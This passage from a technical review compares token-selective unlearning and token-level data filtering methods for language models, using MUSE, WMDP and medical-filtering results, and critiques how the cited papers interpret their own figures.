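| News, gradient ascent | 4.9 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 5.9 |
| News, NPO | 0.0 | 45.0 | 109.6 | 42.4 |
| News, SimNPO | 35.3 | 53.0 | −97.2 | 45.8 |
| News, TPO | 29.4 | 54.7 | −6.1 | 43.7 |
| Books, before unlearning | 99.7 | 45.9 | −57.1 | 69.4 |
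| Books, retrained | 13.9 | 30.1 | 0 | 69.0 |
| Books, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.2 | 3.7 |
| Books, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −27.9 | 10.6 |
| Books, SimNPO | 0.0 | 1.6 | −25.8 | 52.7 |
| Books, TPO | 0.3 | 3.0 | −21.8 | 40.2 |

On the news articles, TPO has by far the best privacy score, and its recall is closer to the retrained model's than SimNPO's is. But it removed few of the facts. Knowledge of the forget articles fell by 9 points, when it needed to fall by 32 to match the retrained model. One would expect the opposite from a method that targets informative words. SimNPO, which doesn't select words, removed slightly more of the facts and preserved slightly more of the retained knowledge.

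On the books, SimNPO did clearly better than TPO. It kept 12.5 points more of the retained knowledge and forgot at least as much by both forget scores. TPO's only advantage is a privacy score 4 points closer to zero. Zhou and colleagues call the two methods' utility comparable and say TPO forgets better, which partly fits the news results but not the book results. Every method pushed recall far below the 13.9 of a model never trained on the books, so by that standard they all removed too much.

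None of these runs shows what the word labels contributed. On MUSE, Zhou and colleagues didn't test TPO's loss on every word. They also didn't test NPO on only the words DistilBERT selected, although they had tested it on only the words ChatGPT selected on TOFU. In addition, they tuned TPO's $\beta$ but left NPO's at its default.

### Selected tokens in news articles

On the news articles, Wan and colleagues compare Selective Unlearning with uniform gradient ascent that uses the same retain training. Selective Unlearning scored only 0.02 or 0.03 higher on retained knowledge. The table also shows the forgetting scores and two versions of NPO, one with the same retain training and one with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The retrained model's scores come from Zhou and colleagues, whose starting model has the same rounded scores as Wan and colleagues'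 starting model.

| Method | Forget: recall | Forget: knowledge | Retain: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Retrained | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Selective Unlearning, n-gram assistants | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Selective Unlearning, Mistral assistants | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| NPO + prediction penalty | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
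| NPO + retain training | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

A model that never saw these articles scores 0.20 and 0.32 on the two forget measures, because some answers are easy to guess and news prose is partly predictable. NPO with the prediction penalty almost matches those figures and keeps more of the retained knowledge than either version of Selective Unlearning. Wan and colleagues instead treat zero as the ideal for both scores, and by that standard NPO forgets too little. The average scores can also hide individual facts that the model still remembers. When asked how much a Scottish deposit scheme would add to the price of a drink, the model trained with NPO and the penalty still gave the correct "20p", which a retrained model would be unlikely to know.

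Wan and colleagues also tested general knowledge with MMLU after unlearning the news articles. The n-gram version scored 0.26, the Mistral version 0.19 and the baseline 0.21. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 0.25, and all three models did about the same as guessing or worse. Wan and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a win for the n-gram version.

The selection gain may be small because the selector marks too much of a long text. For the news articles, Wan and colleagues used 5-gram assistants, which predict a word from the four before it. Few runs of four words in an article occur anywhere else. After "nobody was left in", the assistant trained on all the data would predict "the" with certainty, while the one trained on the retain set would have no data for the phrase. Unless the models fall back on shorter runs, the gap between their probabilities is close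 to 1 and "the" becomes a target. The loss also covers two tokens on either side of each target, so selection on long documents could be close to uniform ascent. Wan and colleagues don't say what share of the text they selected, but they found that the threshold mattered more on these articles than on TOFU.

Training settings seem to matter more than token selection here. NPO with retain training kept 0.30 of the retained knowledge in Wan and colleagues' runs, which made 18 passes through the data, and 0.42 in Zhou and colleagues' runs, which made 10. Both used the same benchmark, learning rate and batch size. The difference of 0.12 is four times the gain from selecting tokens.

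### Hazardous knowledge in technical text

In WMDP, a model unlearns from technical passages and then answers separate multiple-choice questions that cover the field as a whole. Zhou and colleagues didn't test their word labels on WMDP.

Wu and Zhou tested TokenUnlearn after adapting it to text without questions. The adapted method hides noun phrases in the passage, rather than nouns in a question, and scores the tokens that complete the passage. This should separate technical words from connectives such as "however", which depend little on the nouns before them. It has no obvious way to separate dangerous biology from harmless biology, because the later words of a vaccine article depend on its nouns just as much as those of a dangerous text do.

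The results for Qwen 3 8B are below, first with the loss applied to all tokens, then with it applied only to the highest-scoring ones (hard selection). Before unlearning, the model scored 75.9% on the biology questions, 54.3% on cybersecurity and 66.3% on MMLU.

| Loss | Biology (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 49.3 → 47.2 | 33.6 → 31.6 | 56.2 → 58.6 |
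| WGA | 43.1 → 41.5 | 28.7 → 26.0 | 58.2 → 60.4 |
| NPO | 42.6 → 40.8 | 28.0 → 25.4 | 57.1 → 61.6 |
| RMU | 42.4 → 42.0 | 30.2 → 26.2 | 57.5 → 62.3 |

With NPO, selection recovered about half of the general knowledge that uniform unlearning destroyed. Both hazard scores also fell slightly, so a weaker penalty alone probably doesn't explain the recovery, because it should have left more hazardous knowledge behind. On Llama 2 7B, selection raised MMLU by 0.6 to 3.8 points and lowered the hazard scores with every loss function. This is the best evidence that token selection can help unlearn knowledge spread over many words, although Wu and Zhou did not include a control with randomly chosen tokens.

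The improvement in forgetting is small. Selection with NPO brought accuracy on the cybersecurity questions down to the 25% expected from guessing, but left biology almost 16 points above that level. Graded weights based on the same token scores were less reliable than hard selection. Hard selection beat uniform weights on all 32 evaluation results, counting both models and a test of conversational quality, while graded weights beat uniform weights on 25.

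Koh and colleagues found no such benefit from entropy. When they compared methods at an MMLU accuracy of about 35%, entropy did no better than the named-entity mask. Their model, StableLM Zephyr 3B, had started at 45%, so with every method it lost about half of its accuracy above chance.

The differences between methods are small for a test of this size. With 1,273 biology questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so entropy weighting's 0.9-point lead over NPO is within that error. Its 3.4-point lead over uniform ascent is more substantial, but marking names with a parser gave the same lead.

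The weak result for entropy fits the finding in *ALTER* that the high-entropy tokens in WMDP texts were mostly connectives. TokenUnlearn relies on nouns, but marking every noun isn't enough in technical writing. Koh and colleagues' noun mask scored 31.3% on cybersecurity, worse than uniform ascent.

### When only "Paris" is the target

Even a perfect mask might not protect the harmless part of a field. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) made a model unlearn only the word "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris". The model also unlearned "Rome" as the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly, but the false statement that Italy's capital is Paris was unaffected. They suggest that the model mostly forgot how to understand the word "capital" in this context.

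A follow-up paper, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), found a cosine similarity of 0.84 between the updates for the Spain and Madrid facts. Cosine similarity is 1 if the updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A simplified calculation shows why the overlap is so large. Suppose the loss on "Paris" changes one weight matrix through a single position in the text. The update is then $g\,a^{\top}$, where $a$ is the vector of activations entering the matrix and $g$ is the gradient arriving at its output. With $a'$ and $g'$ for the fact about Madrid,

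$$\cos\big(g\,a^{\top},\, g'a'^{\top}\big) = \cos(g, g')\,\cos(a, a')$$

If the activations have a similarity of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, the updates have a similarity of 0.84. Sondej and Yang found that activations were very similar across such facts, and gradients somewhat less similar. A token mask determines which of these products enter the total update, but it doesn't change the vectors inside them. A real update sums products from several positions, so the equation is only a guide.

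Sentences about dangerous and harmless biology probably overlap in the same way. Sondej and colleagues think unlearning hazardous facts probably also removes many benign biological concepts, though the experiment with capitals doesn't test this. Their remedies filter the update and don't change which tokens are chosen. The earlier method changes a weight only if the forget and retain gradients have the same sign there. The later method removes directions common to many texts from $a$ and $g$ before multiplying the two.

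Sondej and Yang's choice of forget text is more relevant to token selection. They generated three simple sentences for each WMDP question they used (432 sentences for 144 biology questions) and unlearned those instead of long technical passages. Short statements of single facts recreate some of the conditions that make TOFU easy. But this approach requires a list of the dangerous facts, which a company that wants to remove a whole field may not have.

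### Filtering tokens before training

The strongest results on locating a whole field of knowledge token by token come from filtering training data rather than from unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove tokens from a model's original training data so that it never learns from them.

In the simplest version of filtering, the marked tokens get a weight of 0 in the ordinary training loss. Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned from those tokens and lowers their probabilities. Labelling mistakes therefore have different effects. If a filter wrongly marks an "of", the model misses one of millions of chances to learn the word, whereas a forget loss makes the word less likely. But a company can't use a filter to answer a deletion request about a finished model without training a new one.

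Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in because the models they could train were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. For models with 521 million parameters, they tried filtering between 3% and 50% of the text. At the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens left the models better at predicting biology text than filtering whole documents did.

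Token filtering had a large advantage over document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters. The best token-filtered model used about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little accuracy on biology questions.

To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which a person can describe. They kept 600 features related to medicine. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active on it. The label then spreads to any neighbour on which at least one feature is active, and this repeats until no more tokens are added. This marks the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".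 Unlike Selective Unlearning's fixed five-token window, the span can grow with the phrase and stop where the medical content ends.

Running this tool on a full training corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of a token. A word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and the words that show which meaning applies may come later. Confidence and entropy scores use only the preceding text, so they would miss those later words. The classifier also learned from labels for both medical and non-medical text, whereas an entropy score does not depend on which field a company wants to remove.

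A token with a weight of 0 is still part of the context the model uses to predict later words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tried replacing each marked token with a placeholder. They measured how much medical text each model needed to regain an unfiltered model's performance. At the largest size, a model trained with masked losses needed about 3 times as much as one unlearned with RMU, and a model trained with placeholders needed about 13 times as much as the RMU model. RMU doesn't select tokens, so this comparison doesn't show how well a token-selective unlearning method would work.

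Medicine is also a broader and more recognisable target than the dangerous part of biology, so it's uncertain whether the classifier could separate dangerous biology from the rest. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that labelling by content is also limited because some text improves a model's medical abilities without containing any medical knowledge.
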